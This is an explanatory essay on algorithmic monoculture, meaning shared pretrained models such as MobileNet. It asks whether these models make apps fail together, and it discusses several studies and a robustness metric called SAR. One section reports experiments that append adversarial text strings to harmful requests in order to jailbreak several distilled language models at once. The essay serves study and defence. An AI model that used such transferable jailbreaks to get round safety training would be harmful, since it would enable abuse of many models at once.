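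An adversarial example is closest to a technology attack, since it exploits a flaw in every copy of the network. The workshop suggested artificial diversity as a defence against such attacks. For example, a computer can randomly rearrange where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attack written for one arrangement usually just crashes the program on another. Fine-tuning is perhaps the nearest equivalent for app models, although developers do it for accuracy and nobody has shown that it changes a base model enough to protect an app.

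Birman and Schneider wrote in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and they recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, described flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). One is that adding a second system brings very little diversity, whereas a natural population has millions of different genomes. Similarly, if half the developers who use MobileNet switched to another public network, an attacker might need two inputs instead of one.

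The Air Force workshop also found that nobody had a good way to measure diversity. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a population of systems is varied enough to be safe.

### Failing together without an attacker

Monoculture can also do harm without an attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

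If two firms hire from the same candidates using the same vendor's ranking, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice, however wrong the ranking is, whereas if both use their own staff, the second firm's staff judge the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the vendor's ranking but would hire better people on average if neither used it.

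The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the vendor would do equally well with the vendor or its own staff. A firm relying on its staff would do better if its rival did the same, because the rival would then be weaker and take the best applicant less often. Both firms would therefore do better if both relied on their staff than if both used the vendor.

The result doesn't transfer directly to apps, because a flower identifier and a banknote reader don't compete for anything. But app users can still lose a second opinion, since someone who checks a mole with two apps learns very little from the second if both contain the same model.

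App models usually share only some of their parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same data or models will more often fail the same people. They measured this by dividing how often all the systems fail the same person by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. For example, if two models are each wrong for 10% of people, independent errors would coincide for 1%. If both are wrong for the same 4% of people, the ratio is 4.

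Their tests on shared data mostly support the hypothesis. They trained models for several tasks on credit and census records, using either the same people for every task or a separate sample for each. The error rates in their credit test were almost identical either way, but the models trained on the same people generally failed the same person more often.

The tests on shared models gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built models that detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some kept the backbone of CLIP, a large public model, frozen and trained only a new final layer, as in feature extraction. Others started from CLIP and continued training all of it, and a third group had the same design but started from random weights. The models trained from random weights failed together most often, even though they used no weights from CLIP, followed by those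 with a frozen backbone and then the fully fine-tuned ones. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the peculiarities of one collection of celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied collection.

For text, Bommasani and colleagues adapted the public model RoBERTa to four tasks. Models with a frozen backbone again failed together more than fully fine-tuned ones. A third method, BitFit, leaves 99.92% of the public model's weights unchanged, but its models failed together about as often as the fully fine-tuned ones. They conclude that the number of shared weights is probably the wrong way to think about model sharing.

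That is a problem for the similarity scores in the app studies, which measure how many layers stayed the same. A high score shows where a model came from, but it may poorly predict how often two apps fail together. However, these tests measured ordinary errors, and adversarial examples might behave differently.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, cite this study as support for the hypothesis. That is fair for the shared data but overstates the evidence for the image models. They use a simpler measure, the conjunctive error, which is how often all the models are wrong on the same input. They also explain why shared data can produce such errors. Suppose 1% of the photographs people take are of some unusual kind. A random set of 100 photographs then has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. If five developers train on the same 100 photographs, there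 is a 37% chance that all five models have the same gap. If each developer collects a separate 100, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can fix such a gap, whatever training method the developers use. A public pretrained model might have a similar gap where its training pictures lack some kind of scene, although developers could fill it with their own pictures.

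### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture does less harm than critics suppose. They say a quick analogy with farming shouldn't convince anyone, and examine three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. The applicant a shared algorithm ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one. Sharing an algorithm may change who misses out, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect it to exclude a particular social group more often.

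Another objection concerns people's control over their own results. A single algorithm might leave applicants no way to improve their chances, or it might make cheating easier by giving everyone the same target. Hedden and Raghavan find that these considerations count both for and against using a single algorithm.

They take the objection about information more seriously. Separate algorithms can pick up different information, so together they are more likely to identify a good candidate whom a single algorithm would miss. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality. Firms did better still when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate ones, though the authors admit that building one may be impractical.

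Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the exclusion objection is that jobs are limited, so rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another. This doesn't help with crafted inputs, because if an altered picture gets past 19 content filters, no other filter becomes stricter. They accept that the argument needs a limited number of places. Every film festival could give its best-actor prize to the same person, so a shared ranking there would probably exclude more people.

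They mention computer security only in a footnote. Their closest discussion to adversarial examples is about applicants who raise their scores without becoming better candidates. In one model they cite, this works best when there is a single test to aim at. An average over several algorithms would be harder to exploit, but a phone app using that defence would have to store and run several different networks, which takes storage and battery power.

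### Counting how many inputs an attacker needs

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, offer a way to measure how far a group of models has the same weaknesses. They start with an ordinary input, such as a picture, and set a limit on how much an attacker may change it. They then choose what share of the models the attacker has to fool. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is:

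SAR = smallest number of different inputs that together fool the chosen share of models ÷ number of models

A low value means the attacker needs only a few inputs. The table shows invented results for ten models, of which the attacker has to fool eight (80%).

| What the attacker finds | Inputs needed | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| One input fools eight models | 1 | 0.1 |
| One input fools six models, and the others need one each | 3 | 0.3 |
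| No input fools more than one model | 8 | 0.8 |
| One input fools seven models, and nothing fools the other three | Can't reach eight | 1 |

In the second row, the attacker uses one input for the six models and two more to reach eight.

The last row shows why a single SAR value can mislead. SAR is defined as 1 when the attacker can't reach the target, so it is 1 here even though seven of the models have the same weakness. If the target were 70%, SAR would be 0.1. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore calculate it for a range of targets. The lowest possible SAR also depends on the number of models, and is 0.1 for ten models and 0.01 for 100.

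SAR can also differ between cases where attacks on individual apps succeed at the same rate. Huang and Chen defeated 38 of 53 apps. If one picture could have fooled all 38, SAR for fooling that share of the 53 would be 0.02 (1/53). If each app needed its own picture, it would be 0.72 (38/53).

Finding the smallest number of inputs exactly is usually impractical. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it with a greedy method. They craft one input to fool as many models as possible, set aside the models it fools, and repeat with the rest until they reach the target. This can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose that among six models, one input fools models 1 to 4, another fools 1, 2 and 5, and a third fools 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method picks the first input and then needs the other two to fool models 5 and 6, although those two alone would have fooled all six.

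The researchers prove a limit on how much the greedy method can overestimate the number when the attack is perfect. For a target of eight models, the estimate is at most about 3.1 times the true value. Real attacks also miss inputs that would have worked, and nobody can put a general limit on that error. A low estimate therefore shows that a few inputs are enough to fool a group, but a high estimate doesn't prove that the models are diverse.

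### Digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested SAR on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built three groups of 20 networks. Those in the least varied group had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. The middle group also varied in training examples and settings, and the most varied group added several designs.

The most varied group had a clearly higher SAR than the other two, and kept this lead when the researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures, as one would expect if SAR measures diversity. But the varied group was also more accurate (99.2% on average, against 98.0% and 98.3%) and consisted mostly of convolutional networks, which the other groups didn't contain. Some of its lead could come from its networks being individually harder to fool.

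The researchers then trained the 20 networks in the most varied group further on 240,000 digit pictures labelled by one larger network, the teacher. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. As training went on, attacks on each network succeeded about as often as before, but an attacker needed substantially fewer pictures to fool 85% of the networks.

That is good evidence that individual attack rates can hide a growing monoculture, but weaker evidence that the students inherited the teacher's weaknesses. The teacher was right on 99.5% of the standard test digits, so most of its labels were probably correct. Training 20 networks on the same 240,000 pictures might make them more alike whoever labelled the pictures, as Bommasani and colleagues found with shared data. The researchers don't report a comparison group trained on labels from different teachers or on the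 true labels.

### Language models that learned from the same teacher

The same researchers tested three groups of language models before and after training on a common teacher's outputs. They added short strings of text to harmful requests and counted a model as fooled if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. In one group of ten small models, trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, SAR at 85% fell by 15.0% and the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

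Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained two groups of models, one with five Qwen models and one Llama model and the other with eight models from five developers. They trained both groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of added texts needed per request, which is SAR multiplied by the number of models.

| Models to fool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
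|---|---|---|---|
| All of the six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All of the eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number fell at every step, but by different amounts. Training on DeepSeek-R1 had little effect on the six models but a large one on the eight, and the pattern was reversed for the Claude outputs. Half of the six models already needed only 1.22 texts on average before the training, so that figure could hardly fall further.

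Some of the decline may come from something other than weaknesses the models share. The researchers set SAR to 1 when the attack never reached its target for a request, so the average would fall if attacks became more successful. They also list the six original models as base models without safety training. Such a model may continue a harmful request as if it were any other text, without giving a usable answer. Training on a teacher's outputs may make it more likely to answer, which would make it easier to attack for reasons unrelated to the other models.

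The paper is inconsistent about which version of Claude the researchers used. The abstract, main results and table above refer to Claude Opus 4.6, while the introduction and parts of the appendix refer to Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the Opus 4.5 passages concern a separate test of models that other people had trained on outputs "attributed to" that version, so the researchers may have used both. But the appendix also describes the main group of eight as trained on Opus 4.5. The figures in the table are best cited as results for Opus 4.6, with a note about the inconsistency.

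The paper also describes the harmful requests in two ways. It reports results averaged over 100 requests from a collection called HarmBench, but its settings for the same type of attack list 25 requests from another collection, AdvBench.

### Distillation is not a shared backbone

These results come from distillation, in which a student model keeps its own design and learns from the teacher's answers without copying its weights. Developers fine-tune MobileNet, which means starting from a copy of its weights, so the results can't replace a test of app models.

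The language models in the SAR study mostly came from separate starting points and then learned from one teacher, which should make them more alike. Apps built on MobileNet start with identical models and then train them on different pictures, so their models should become less alike. If developers freeze the whole backbone, their apps probably share more weaknesses than models that learned from one teacher, because the apps compute the same features. This is only an inference, and the mixed results for CLIP are a reason for caution.

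The SAR study shows that two models can become alike without sharing any weights. Researchers who compare an app's layers with a public model's would classify a distilled copy as unrelated. They could also make the opposite mistake if two apps share most of their layers but respond differently to the same altered picture.

### The test that app models need

Real apps would be the best subjects, but too few of them have models that do the same task. Huang and Chen found only 24 models based on MobileNet V1 or V2 in 63,112 apps, and those did many different tasks. Researchers would probably have to build most of the models themselves, as Huang and Chen did with their flower classifiers, and then check the results on a smaller set of real apps.

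A test of whether a public pretrained model causes shared weaknesses would need at least three groups of models, all the same size and trained for the same task on separate sets of pictures.

| Group | Starting point | What the models have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | The published MobileNet weights | Design and weights |
| Shared design | MobileNet with random weights, different for each model | Design only |
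| Different bases | Public networks of different designs | Neither, though the bases may have learned from the same pictures |

The groups should also be similar in accuracy, and their models should be about equally easy to fool individually. Otherwise, a group could have a low SAR simply because its models are weak. The researchers would use the same original pictures and the same limit on changes for every group, and count a model as fooled only if it had classified the original picture correctly. They would craft each altered picture to fool as many models as possible, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did, and report the number of pictures needed for several targets.

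If eight of the ten models with the shared base needed two pictures and eight of the ten with different bases needed seven, that would be strong evidence that reuse creates a monoculture. If both groups needed two, the attack would work on image networks in general, and replacing MobileNet would not help. If the models with the shared design also needed only two, the weakness would come from MobileNet's design rather than its published weights.

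A real attacker is unlikely to have unpacked every app, so the researchers could craft pictures using only the public base model, or half of the models, and count how many of the remaining models the pictures fool. They should also run each picture through the app's own code, since cropping, resizing and 8-bit weights could all stop an attack from working.

When the researchers test real apps, they should count several apps from one company as one developer and test exact copies of a model separately. Including the 19 apps that share an explicit-picture filter would sharply lower SAR without showing whether weaknesses survive retraining. The wildlife identifiers are a better place to start because the same bird photograph is a sensible input for all of them.

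SAR assumes that all the models take the same kind of input and choose from the same kind of answers, so the researchers would have to redefine it for apps with different jobs. They could count alterations instead of pictures, adding the same pattern to a suitable photograph for each app and recording which apps change their answer. Such a pattern may also fool apps that have nothing in common, so the comparison with apps built on different bases would be just as important.

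Researchers could use the same groups of models to test whether apps with a common base fail together on ordinary photographs. The earlier attack studies discarded pictures that an app got wrong. Researchers would keep them and use the ratio from Bommasani and colleagues to check how often the apps' errors coincide. This test would need no attack, and it would cover the errors that users are most likely to meet.
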